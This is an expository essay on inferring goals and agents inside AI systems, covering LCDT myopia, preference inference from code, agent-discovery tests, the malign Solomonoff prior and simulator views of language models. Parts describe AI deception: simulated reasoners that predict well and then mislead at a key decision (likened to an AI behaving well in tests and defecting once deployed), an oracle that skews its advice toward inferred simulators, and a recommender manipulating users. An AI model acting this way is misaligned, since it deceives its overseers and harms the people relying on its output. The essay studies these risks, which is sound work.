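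The agent might accept any damage to other agents' prospects for a tiny gain elsewhere, if the damage works only through those agents' choices. The author replied that developers would see this behaviour in training, and that an agent imitating HCH wouldn't do it unless HCH would.

With imitation, however, the labelling problem arises inside the agent, because an accurate simulation of a tree of people presumably contains parts that count as agents. When the agent considers a change to make its simulation faster or more accurate, it will ignore any effect that passes through those parts, so it may misjudge which changes help. The author called this "a real concern". The agent might find a way to simulate people without creating agents, which could be safer, but there may be no efficient way to do it.

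LCDT also doesn't stop others from exploiting the agent's uncertainty about whether it is a copy. A hostile agent could run 1,000 copies of it and reward them for a certain action. Like Ann in front of the boxes, the LCDT agent might think it is probably one of the copies and take that action. The hostile agent could give the reward through a simple rule that checks what each copy does. LCDT wouldn't cut the link between the action and the reward, because the rule is not an agent.

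### Plans that need a later self

An LCDT agent assumes that its current action can't influence its own later decisions, just as it assumes for other agents' decisions. Suppose the agent would lose 1 unit of utility by writing itself a reminder, and the reminder would lead it to do something worth 10 tomorrow. The agent values writing the reminder at −1, for the same reason as posting the sign. It can even see a benefit in deleting itself to free disk space, since it assumes that its future self will produce the same output regardless.

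The agent may still start some multi-step plans, depending on its prior over its own actions. Suppose it can lay foundations today for a cost of 1, and a finished building is worth 10. Tomorrow it will finish the building only if it finds the foundations. If its prior assigns probability m to laying them, it expects its later self to finish with probability m, whatever it does today. Laying the foundations is then worth 10m − 1. An agent that is sure it won't start expects a loss of 1, while one that gives itself an even chance of starting expects a gain of 4.

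A reader saw a dilemma in this. If designers give the agent a prior that it will do nothing from now on, it won't gather information or think a problem through, because both help only through later decisions. If they give it a more realistic prior, it will plan for the long term again, which brings back some of what myopia was meant to prevent. The author agreed that this was a fair concern for an agent that solves problems directly, and again pointed to simulation as the way to make LCDT useful.

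In a November 2021 post, evhub presented LCDT as a proof of concept for an optimising system whose only behaviour is imitating HCH. evhub predicted that a final solution wouldn't look much like LCDT, because LCDT needs an explicit definition of an agent and a more natural kind of myopia might not. Other writers have continued to refer to LCDT, including in an April 2026 post on getting long-term forecasts from short-sighted AI systems.

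## A poker player with a model of her opponent

LCDT works only if the agent's model correctly labels other people's decisions. Anyone who wants to read an agent's goals from its code needs similar labels, because the code may contain a model of a person whose goals the agent doesn't share. Stuart Armstrong, who studies how an AI could infer what people want, illustrates the problem with a hand of poker.

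Alice has four tens, and only one combination of cards would let Bob beat her. A random hand would almost never contain it, but Bob has been playing very confidently. The other players have folded. Bob has raised, and Alice can either call, which leads to a showdown, or fold. Alice may want the money. But she may be more interested in Bob, and think he will be more receptive to her later if he wins. In that case, she wants to lose as much to him as she can.

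### Two estimates and a threshold

Armstrong gives Alice a short program that makes two estimates. One comes from her cards and the board, and assumes that Bob has a random hand. The other comes from Bob's behaviour. The program mixes them with a weight a between 0 and 1:

```
Alice(her cards, the board, Bob's behaviour):
    P = a × (estimate from the cards) + (1 − a) × (estimate from Bob's behaviour)
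    if P > 0.5: return Call
    otherwise: return Fold
```

Suppose the cards give an estimate of 0.9 and Bob's behaviour gives 0.1. P is then 0.1 + 0.8a, so Alice calls if a is above 0.5. A player who is trying to lose can use the same program with "<" in place of ">".

| Weight on the cards | P | Trying to win (">") | Trying to lose ("<") |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.9 | Calls | Folds |
| a = 0 | 0.1 | Folds | Calls |

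Alice's decision to call or fold is ambiguous. If she calls, she may trust her cards and want to win, or she may trust her reading of Bob and want to lose.

The ">" in the code identifies the player who is trying to win only if P is Alice's chance of winning. The estimate from the cards rises as her hand improves, so it is hard to interpret as anything else. The estimate from Bob's behaviour falls as he looks more confident, and its meaning depends on how Alice interprets his confidence. If she thinks it means a strong hand, 0.1 is her own chance of winning, but if she thinks he is a bluffer who looks confident when his cards are weak, 0.1 is Bob's chance of winning.

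The program with ">" and a = 0 folds. If 0.1 is Alice's chance of winning, she is saving her money, but if it is Bob's, she is folding a hand she expects to win. Relabelling the model of Bob therefore reverses her apparent goal, even though the code stays the same.

Asking Alice what she wants may not help, because people have strong reasons to mislead each other about both poker and attraction. Watching her for longer seems more promising, but Armstrong's post *Figuring out what Alice wants* argues that even this couldn't settle the question. He accepts that an ordinary woman who wanted money would eventually behave differently from one who wanted Bob, for example when he flirted with her or she saw his cards. But he claims that another possible Alice wants Bob and yet acts in every situation exactly like the one who wants money. She would be very odd, but no observation of her behaviour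 could rule her out.

### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove a general version of this claim. They split an agent into a reward function R, which scores every action in every state from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills and biases and, in Alice's case, her model of Bob. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

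The theorem is that for every policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because p can output π whatever reward it receives. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so more observation wouldn't help. The following planner-reward pairs all fit an Alice who plays well for money.

| Planner | Reward | What it says about Alice |
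|---|---|---|
| Seeks the most reward | Money won | She wants money and plays well |
| Seeks the least reward | Money lost | She wants to lose money and always does the opposite |
| Ignores the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine |
| Seeks the most reward | 1 for each action she in fact takes | She wants to do exactly what she does |

The second row negates both the planner and the reward. If −p is the planner that gives each reward the policy p would give the negative of that reward, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the policy is unchanged.

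The choice of pair matters to an assistant that wants to act on Alice's behalf. The assistant's regret is the difference between the most reward it could have obtained for her and the reward it did obtain. Mindermann and Armstrong adapt an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives it at least half the greatest possible regret.

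Preferring simple explanations is often enough to get around theorems of this kind. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore measure each pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A program that outputs any fitting pair needs only a little extra code to run the planner on the reward, obtain the policy, and build one of the strange pairs from it. If the simplest fitting pair takes a million bits and the extra code takes 500, the strange pairs in the last two rows take at most 1,000,500. Negating both parts of a pair also takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish a sensible pair from its opposite. The proof assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly, because someone could always invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol.

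Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a real person would be much more complex than the strange pairs. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers have influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this bias is in each person and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

One critic objected that a complicated account can still be the shortest way to generate a complicated person's behaviour. The critic also thought the argument would count equally against physics, since we could explain everything that happens by putting it all in the initial conditions and having laws that do nothing. This seems a fair objection to the informal argument, but a weaker one to the result about double negation. A physicist can accept laws with two minus signs that cancel, because the predictions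 are the same. But an assistant takes the reward out of the planner-reward pair and pursues it with its own planner, so only one minus sign remains.

### What the code adds

The theorem uses only the agent's policy, but the agent's code contains more than its policy. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong considers three ways to learn about the model behind someone's judgements. We could read the model directly. We could look for regret and surprise, which show that events differed from what the model predicted. Or we could trust certain statements, such as those a sober, relaxed person makes in confidence to a computer. Only reading the model directly can distinguish two agents who behave identically in every situation.

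How an estimate changes with learning can show what it represents. Suppose Alice's estimate, based on Bob's behaviour, is 0.5 when he looks confident, and he then wins eight of ten such showdowns. The estimate is tracking Alice's chance of winning if it moves towards 0.2, and Bob's if it moves towards 0.8. If it also uses Alice's cards and rises when they improve, we have more reason to treat it as the chance that her cards beat his.

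Armstrong uses the party game Codenames to show what happens when the learning goes wrong. One player gives a one-word clue and the number of cards it refers to, and a teammate guesses the cards. The remaining cards are Dolphin, New York, Comet and Lice. Bob wants Alice to pick Dolphin, so he says "Aquatic, 1". Her program has a map of how closely Bob associates different words, and it picks the card nearest to his clue. The map wrongly puts New York, a coastal city, nearest. Every time Alice learns more about Bob's associations, the map gets worse.

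If we judge the map only by its learning, it looks like a deliberate inversion of Bob's associations, and Alice seems to be trying to lose. But Armstrong thinks we could say that Alice is trying to understand her teammate and failing if the map clearly works as a map of words in other contexts and is part of a larger model that becomes active when she sees Bob and that her program uses whenever it predicts anything about him.

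Neither test helps with the short poker program, because the program doesn't improve its estimate with experience and uses it for only one purpose. Armstrong argues that only a few interpretations make sense once a program is rich enough and closely enough connected to the world. Some philosophers deny that we can ever derive the meaning of a program's symbols from its code.

A reader of Armstrong's posts raised a problem specific to agents that simulate others. Armstrong had suggested looking for an agent's preferences in its models of situations and in the labels that mark some outcomes as better than others. The reader pointed out that someone who models you is running a small copy of you, and that the copy has its own models and labels. A search through Alice's program might therefore find a label that marks Bob winning as good. We would need a rule for deciding which labels are Alice's,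 and Armstrong didn't give one in his reply. He also accepts that treating even the right labels as someone's real preferences is an assumption that goes beyond what we can observe.

### The search for the worst reply

The minimax rule for game trees raises the same problem in a program simple enough to examine piece by piece. Someone who found only the minimising step, which looks for the reply with the lowest score for the program, might reasonably think it was working for the rival. It might also be trying to help the program and doing so very badly. By the theorem, the replies it picks can't be used to determine which reading is correct.

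The minimising step's place in the program makes both readings implausible. The step returns a score rather than playing a move, and the step above it plays the move with the highest score. The program runs the minimising step only where the rival is due to move. A programmer could replace it with a record of the rival's past replies without changing how the program uses the result, so the step serves as a forecast. Its low scores also help the program against a rival who plays well. In the game tree with moves A and B, the score of 1 for A leads the program to avoid a move that would leave it 2 points worse off.

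Adding a learning component would provide further evidence. If the rival often missed the reply most damaging to the program, a forecast of the rival's play should come to reflect those mistakes, while code that only searched for the most damaging reply should stay the same.

The words "lowest" and "highest" are poor evidence by themselves. A programmer could store every score with its sign reversed. The rival's step would then look for the highest number and the step that chooses the program's move would look for the lowest, but the program would play the same moves. We can tell the host's aim from the rival's because, in both versions, the two steps seek opposite results and only one of them chooses a move. A sceptic could still claim that the whole program aims to lose and always fails, since negating both its planner and its reward leaves the structure intact.

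### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and proposes an experimental test for this. In its example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chooses only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and going left gets it 30% of the time. If someone reverses the odds for the cheese and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left. By contrast, a rock blocking a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

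Further experiments can show what the mouse wants for its own sake. If it usually slipped the wrong way on the ice, it would adapt by heading away from the square more likely to have the cheese. But it stops adapting to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, which shows that its position was only a means of getting the cheese.

A similar experiment might reveal what Alice wants. Suppose she learns that winning this hand won't affect Bob's mood. If she wants money, this gives her no reason to play differently, but if she wants Bob, she no longer has a reason to lose. The short poker program can't respond to the news, so it isn't an agent by this test. Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent either, because it wouldn't adapt if its heater began cooling the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would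 do this, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Similarly, a trained program whose policy no longer changes generally isn't an agent unless its training process is included.

The test can reveal that a system is influencing people even when its reward refers only to a model of them. A system that recommends content may push users towards extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the system's policy would change if people reacted differently to what it showed them. It would if engineers had fitted the model to past users' clicks, because different reactions would change the model and therefore the reward. The system would still be influencing users in pursuit of a goal.

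Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the agents correctly under several assumptions, including that every agent always plays a best response. This assumption excludes the Alice who wants to lose money but always does the opposite of what would achieve that. She would adapt to every experiment just as an Alice who wants money would, so the test can show that Alice cares about money but not whether she wants more or less of it.

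### The copy and its host

By this test, a minimax program that takes the rules of its game as input contains two agents. If a rule change makes a different reply the worst one for the program, the minimising step picks that reply instead. It keeps looking for the lowest score even if the step above stops using its answers, so it seeks that score for its own sake. The step above adapts too, but it seeks the highest score.

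A less detailed description of the same program contains only one agent. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system with an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. These are two agents with different goals in a detailed causal graph, but the whole system is a single agent that tries to influence its reward in a graph that omits the critic's advice. They consider both graphs accurate, and say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the graph includes. Similarly, the host is the only agent in a graph of a minimax program that omits the predicted replies.

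In the detailed graph, the copy adapts to the game it is simulating but not to its effects on the host. Suppose the program began to play whichever move had the lowest score. A real rival who wanted the program to lose and could influence those scores would start giving good moves high scores so that the program avoided them. The minimising step would still return the lowest score it found. Like the thermostat, it would not adapt to the change, so we have to look at whoever built it.

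The programmer who wrote the minimising step wants the program to win, and would rewrite the step if its forecasts made the program lose games. By contrast, when Alice simulates Bobble's AI before trusting it with her savings, she is running code that Bobble chose. If Bobble learned that she had stopped acting on her simulations and trusted the AI blindly, it would tell the AI to steal. The minimising step and the simulated AI both run inside someone else's decision procedure, but the step and its programmer adapt to benefit the host, while the AI and Bobble adapt to benefit Bobble.

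The test has trouble when the copy and its host want the same thing. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a person and a robot share a goal, and the procedure wrongly treats all their decisions as belonging to one agent. Alice and Bob also share a goal in Codenames, since they win or lose together, so the procedure might merge Alice with both Bob and her model of him. That would do little harm while they agreed, but it would hide the fact that the model of Bob is a separate part, whose aims could diverge from Alice's if the real Bob changed sides.

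### Goals as an interpreter's stance

All these tests assume there is a correct answer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different approach, the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and use this to predict what it will do. On this view, we are justified in saying it has a goal if saying so helps us predict its behavior.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a number. For a single choice, they predict that an agent with utility U picks action d with probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d]), where E[U | d] is the utility it expects from d. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it gets closer to always choosing the best action. They find the β that best predicts the agent's behaviour and measure how much better this prediction is than a random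 guess. A mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. The measure would therefore rate the minimising step equally highly for seeking low scores and for avoiding high ones. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the measure could give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance, but they leave this out for simplicity. Their measure also depends on which outcomes we consider. If the outcomes include the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for wanting to do exactly what it does, as the last Alice in the table does.

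Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett interprets agents to predict them, while Armstrong wants to know what people prefer so that an AI can satisfy those preferences. He thinks a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly and conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational.

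A reader named Veedrac rejected this, arguing that people really do like some things more than others. Anyone who denies that Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, on this view, has made a factual mistake. Veedrac compared a reward function to a temperature scale. We could just as simply assign higher numbers to colder objects, but some objects would still be hotter than others. If Veedrac is right, the theorem shows that we can choose between scales, not that preferences are subjective. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer wouldn't find any specific set of preferences in us, and that it is enough for us to find them in ourselves and each other.

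Veedrac's argument relies on feelings, so it is more persuasive when applied to a person than to a few lines of poker code. Even if goals are only interpretations, some interpretations are worse than others. Someone who mistook the minimising step's goal for the whole program's goal would expect the program to play badly, but it plays well. An interpreter can choose freely only between interpretations that predict the same behaviour, such as a planner and reward, and the same pair with both negated.

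People rarely notice this choice when they interpret each other. Most would agree that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong attributes this agreement to people having similar mental machinery, which they use to assess others as well as themselves. He proposes building this assumption into an AI, so that it treats one person's model of another as evidence of what the other wants. One reader of his posts added that people probably model each other by simulation. If so, anyone who judges what Alice wants by imagining themselves at the poker table is also simulating her, and is likely to simulate a human even if Alice is a program.

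## A predictor whose best hypothesis contains agents

Someone who imagines being in Alice's place at the poker table has their own reasons for wanting to know what she will do. A system that only forecasts the next item in a stream of data has no rival to beat and no payoff of its own. But if its most accurate forecasts come from simulating agents, those agents may have aims, and they may consider who will read the forecast when they choose what to do.

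### Weighing every program

The standard example is a method that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents it as an attempt at a universal predictor, which would eventually learn any pattern that a computer could produce. The method treats every possible computer program as an explanation of the data so far, and gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) writes the probability of a string of bits x as

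M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and alternates 0 and 1 forever, and the other is 14 bits long and prints 0101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%.

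If some program p predicts all the data correctly, M(x) never falls below that program's weight. The method's total loss therefore never exceeds ℓ(p) bits, however long the data run, where the loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability the method gave to the bit that occurred. Sterkenburg proves a similar bound for programs that output probabilities.

But no computer can run Solomonoff's method, so real systems can only approximate it. Sterkenburg traces the reason to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Anyone could defeat a computable version as Ben defeated Ann at matching pennies, by running it and always writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 50%.

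### Reasoners inside short programs

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents with their own goals might control the method's predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail, in roughly six steps.

1. The weights depend on a program's length and not on its running time, so a very short program can simulate an entire world for as long as it likes.
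2. Some of these worlds will develop reasoning beings, who may come to control much of their world.
3. To count as a prediction, the program also needs a rule for reading bits out of its world, such as "report the state of this cell every million steps".
4. Inhabitants who discover that their physics is simple can infer that someone, somewhere, may be giving their world weight in a prediction. They can work out which places a short rule would read, and take control of those places.
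5. They can simulate other worlds, find the people who rely on Solomonoff's method for important decisions, and output exactly the data those people are seeing. Their program then keeps its weight as other programs fail.
6. When an important decision arrives, they output whatever forecast will lead the people to act as they want.

Such a roundabout program could be shorter than a direct description of the data. Xu compares this to a version of the programming language Python in which the programmer has to type every character ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to call ordinary Python and write the rest in that. Similarly, a direct description of a camera's output has to specify the laws of physics and pick out one camera from everything in the universe. The inhabitants' program has to specify only their own simple world and a simple rule for reading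 it, because the inhabitants find the camera themselves.

Xu estimates how many bytes it takes to describe a world with reasoning inhabitants, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules take as little as 4 to 6 bytes, an 8-by-8 starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8, and a rule for reading one cell might take 2. Allowing for error, Xu puts the total between 10 and 1,000 bytes. Anyone using the predictor for an important decision would probably have given it at least a megabyte of data. These are guesses, and nobody knows whether a starting pattern that small can produce intelligent life.

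If the inhabitants' program is only 10 bits shorter than the direct description, it has 1,024 times the weight, and data that both predict correctly never change this ratio. The inhabitants can also specialise. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so they can concentrate on people whose version of the method favours their world. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion people have such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. Giving up on all other data would gain the inhabitants another 30 to 40 bits.

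The guarantee doesn't rule this out. If the direct description is 1,000 bits long, the method can lose up to 1,000 bits in total. A forecast that gives the truth a probability of 1 in 1,024 loses 10 bits, so the guarantee allows about 100 such errors, at any time. The inhabitants could forecast accurately for decades and then use the trust they had gained to mislead with one forecast, much as an AI might comply in every test and stop once it saw proof that it was in real use.

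### Can the inhabitants control their output?

One critic of Christiano's argument objects to the fourth step, arguing that the inhabitants can't observe the output because it doesn't affect their world. For every program that writes a 1 when a certain event occurs, an equally short one writes a 0. The inhabitants therefore can't tell what message they are sending, and have no reason to think that the places that look special to them are the ones that matter.

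Christiano replies that the direct description has the same problem, because a rule that reads the bits from one camera on Earth is also long and arbitrary. The inhabitants' rule only has to be more likely than that one. He supposes, for illustration, that one reading rule in 2^1000 picks out a given camera, while one in 2^600 reads from the most energetic events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation might control. The inhabitants can also send their message through many places at once.

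The critic also doubts that the inhabitants would try, since the effort would take a lot of resources, bring no feedback and probably fail. Christiano points out that a civilisation that tries with a probability of only 1% loses less than 7 bits of weight. The critic answers that goal-directed agents don't behave like this. Someone who gives 1% of their concern to a project doesn't choose at random to care about nothing else one time in a hundred. This objection seems reasonable, since the argument is supposed to rely on the inhabitants being rational.

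Another objection is that a program that predicts well and then turns hostile must be longer than one that simply predicts well. Xu replies that the change needs no extra code because it follows from the inhabitants' reasoning, which the program already contains. If several civilisations want different things, their efforts might cancel out, but Xu thinks they could coordinate. For example, each of 100 civilisations could make the attempt with a probability of 1%.

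A post called *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the inhabitants could understand Solomonoff's method well enough to manipulate it. They would have to do so with much less computing power than the method itself requires, since their world is computable and can't run it at all. One reader answered that such gaps are common, because different algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. The programs discussed earlier, which prove what a rival will do without running it, are one example. But the inhabitants need a fairly precise forecast of how a particular person's method will behave, and nobody has shown that a shortcut to this exists.

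Wyeth, who also worked on the grain of truth problem, used to think that the argument didn't describe an attack. Wyeth's reasoning was that if the best available method of prediction gave significant weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation, then so should we. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth accepts that the method omits the fact that anyone who makes predictions about our world is part of it. None of its hypotheses treats the predictor as a computation inside the world it predicts, so the method treats its data as equally likely to come from the inside of a star or from a sensor on a robot. A direct description of our world therefore needs extra bits to specify the robot. The inhabitants' program needs almost none, because the inhabitants would simulate only decision-makers.

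Wyeth still guesses that the method isn't manipulable in practice. For manipulation to work, the inhabitants' world has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and have a great deal of computing power to spare. The inhabitants have to care about what happens in other universes, and may have to coordinate with rivals they can barely model. The moments when they might intervene also have to be easy to specify. Only a limited number of moments can have short descriptions, so these become rarer over time, and the predictor should gradually learn that nobody is interfering.

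### An oracle that concludes it is simulated

A reviewer of Xu's post argued that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff's method, and that any predictor could be vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, looks for hypotheses about its own inputs rather than the world in general, and can work out what other civilisations would want. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the short programs.

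In Matolcsi's story, humanity asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether to fight an alien civilisation or give in to its territorial demands. The oracle has to estimate the chance that the president will approve of the decision ten years later. It reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so most oracles in its position are in simulations, and that the most likely reason for running them is to influence real oracles. It concludes that typical simulators would favour the aliens, and would show it an approving president if it recommends concessions and a disapproving one if it recommends war, so it recommends concessions.

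To illustrate the reasoning, suppose the oracle thinks that 999 in 1,000 oracles in its position are simulated. Suppose also that in reality, the president would approve of war with probability 90% and of concessions with probability 20%.

| | War | Concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of approval if real | 90% | 20% |
| Probability of approval if simulated | 0% | 100% |
| Oracle's overall probability | 0.09% | 99.92% |
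| Value if a real decision matters a million times more | 900 | 201 |

The last row multiplies each possibility by its importance. Matolcsi argues that the humans should have asked for this, because a real decision affects far more than one made in a small simulation. On this view, the oracle answers the question correctly, and the mistake is to base a decision on the answer. A second problem arises if the oracle concludes that its simulation contains only itself. A farmer in the surrendered territory has good evidence that this is false, but the oracle cannot access the farmer's experience.

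Like the 1,000 copies that could sway an LCDT agent, these simulations change a choice only because an agent is unsure where it is. Here, nobody has to run the simulations. The oracle changes its answer to suit simulators it has only inferred, so the answer serves the aims of agents that may not exist. Matolcsi adds that this probably won't matter for real systems in the near future, since truthful oracles are hard to build and risky to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

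Penalising slow programs would weaken the original argument, because programs whose inhabitants need billions of years to evolve would lose to faster predictors. But a strict time limit also excludes any program that simulates our universe starting from its physics. The winner may instead be a fast predictor that someone would have to examine separately. Xu also mentions a reply from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a fast program can run a search that selects a slower and more dangerous one.

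### Consulting a person or becoming one

Trained neural networks have far too little computing power to simulate a universe. But they learn to predict data that people produced, and reproducing some of a person's reasoning may be a good way to predict that person.

In 2019, researchers discussing learned optimisers (trained systems that themselves search for good options) distinguished two ways such a system could use human-like reasoning. It could simulate human judgement as an outside source of information and use the result for its own task. Or its own algorithm could become a human-like reasoner, because that is an effective way to match what humans do. Only in the second case would the system as a whole have human-like goals.

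A system trained to predict verdicts in criminal trials might consult a simulated judge, or it might become a judge-like reasoner itself. If it consults a simulated judge, the judge's sense of justice affects the forecast in the same way as the defendant's record does, and a lawyer could use the system to find the argument most likely to mislead the judge. If it has become a judge-like reasoner, it reaches a verdict because it finds the verdict just, and it might resist helping the lawyer. The two systems could give the same forecasts throughout training. Telling them apart would require something like the tests for what Alice wants, which change what an action leads to and check whether the system adapts.

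The researchers who drew the distinction called the idea speculative. They thought it most plausible for distinctively human tasks, such as judging court cases or writing fiction, but weren't sure that a system would be likely to imitate a human-like reasoner by becoming one. One participant objected that a system might contain a general-purpose optimiser without being one, since it could use the same machinery to predict other agents and to plan for itself. If so, we could find the machinery and still not know whose goal it was serving at a given moment.

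### An imitated expert who plays badly

A system can be excellent at predicting experts and still choose poor actions itself. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that turn a prediction into an action. The system learns from records of many players, and its user then asks which move is likely, given that the game ends in a win.

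In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so picking them is the best plan. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Suppose the system learns from players who choose at random. A player who starts with a diamond has a 1/4 chance of winning, compared with 1/2 for a player who starts with a heart. Among the winners, hearts are therefore twice as common as diamonds in the first round, and the system picks a diamond only a third of the time.

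The forecast is correct for the players in the data but wrong about the system itself. If the system started with a diamond, it would pick two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did so. It therefore chooses its first move to allow for careless play that it would never produce. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the system already predicts those players perfectly.

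Training the system on its own games does help, because those games contain better second and third moves. If each round trains on the previous round's games, the results in this example are as follows.

| Rounds of retraining | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 83% |
| 3 | 4/5 | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that in games with a finite number of states and rounds, repeating this process leads towards the best possible policy if the original players sometimes tried every move.

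A related failure occurs when a system imitates experts who acted on information missing from its records. Suppose a trader always knows whether a share is about to rise, but the records show only that the trader buys or sells and then makes a profit. A system that imitates the trader has to guess whether to buy or sell, but once it has bought, it predicts a profit, because every purchase in the records led to one. It treats its own guess as evidence of knowledge it doesn't have. Douglas and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when a language model guesses that a paper's author is called Maxwell and then treats the name in its own text as evidence that the guess was right.

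Experiments on small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, tested both failures. For hidden information, the task was to open a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches never changed, but the other five varied, and only the experts in the training data knew them. The trained system couldn't know those five settings, yet it acted as though it had found them. Training on its own attempts cut the measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. The system got better at forecasting whether it had succeeded, but the share of padlocks it opened hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, which makes sense because it still didn't know the five settings.

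To study the other failure, Douglas and colleagues trained a system on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, and had it imitate winners against an opponent who moved at random. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score when it went first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of training on its own games, and to 0.83 after another. But their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't refute the theory, which predicts a fall only in the long run, but it's unclear whether the system played better because it had become more coherent or just because it had seen more good games.

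Developers of AI assistants also train language models on their own outputs, for example in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Douglas and colleagues think this may be one reason the training makes assistants more capable, though their experiments didn't include large language models. They also think developers might use the failures to make a system simulate less dangerous agents, by keeping it mistaken about what it can achieve over several steps.

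### When the optimiser stops listening

Further training may first correct the imitated expert and then largely replace it. Researchers writing about agents and simulators in 2025 described this process as a conversation between a simulated chess grandmaster, who predicts the moves a real grandmaster would make, and an optimiser trained to win. At first the optimiser knows nothing and plays whatever the grandmaster suggests. Later it asks for the reasons behind a move. It then begins to notice mistakes, where the move a real grandmaster would make is not the best one. Eventually it uses the grandmaster only for basic facts, such as how the pieces move.

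They contrast a network trained only to imitate grandmasters with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing to win. The imitator will make a mistake if a grandmaster probably would, while AlphaZero tries to find the best move in every position. Positions in which grandmasters usually go wrong are therefore the best places to tell which one is choosing the moves, since in other positions the two may well play the same move.

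A common training method shows why there may be no single moment at which control passes. In KL-penalised reinforcement learning, which Douglas and colleagues discuss as a relative of their own approach, a system earns reward but pays a penalty for departing from its original predictions. If the original probability of a move a is p₀(a), its reward is r(a), and β sets the size of the penalty, the best policy plays a with probability proportional to

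p₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

Suppose the grandmaster would play move X 90% of the time and move Y 10% of the time, but X wins half its games and Y wins 60%. When β is 0.1, the system still plays X about 77% of the time. When β is 0.02, it plays Y about 94% of the time. The two moves are equally likely when β is about 0.046. Now suppose that in another position Y wins only 51% of its games. With β at 0.02, the system plays Y about 15% of the time, so it usually follows the grandmaster in this position, though it usually overrules the grandmaster in the first.

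The 2025 researchers expect real training to be messier than they describe, especially when developers alternate between training for prediction and training for reward. They hypothesize that the early layers of a network produce the simulation and the later layers act on it.

### The model and its characters

Douglas and colleagues build on a 2023 account by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, who treat a language model as a simulator that can play many roles. At any point, the model plays a weighted mixture of all the characters that fit the text so far, as Solomonoff's method mixes all the programs that fit the data. On this account, when an AI assistant refuses a request, the refusal comes from the character the model is playing, and the model would have given a different answer for a different character.

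The 2025 researchers agree with this for models trained only to predict text. They compare such a model to the laws of physics, which produce agents without having goals themselves. They think reinforcement learning adds something else. In one metaphor they discuss, the model is a stage with animated figures on it, and the later training is a puppeteer who gives the figures consistent preferences. They conclude that current assistants behave more like agents that use a simulator than like simulated agents. Their main evidence is that earlier systems seem to behave as their training would suggest, AlphaZero like an agent and text predictors like simulators.

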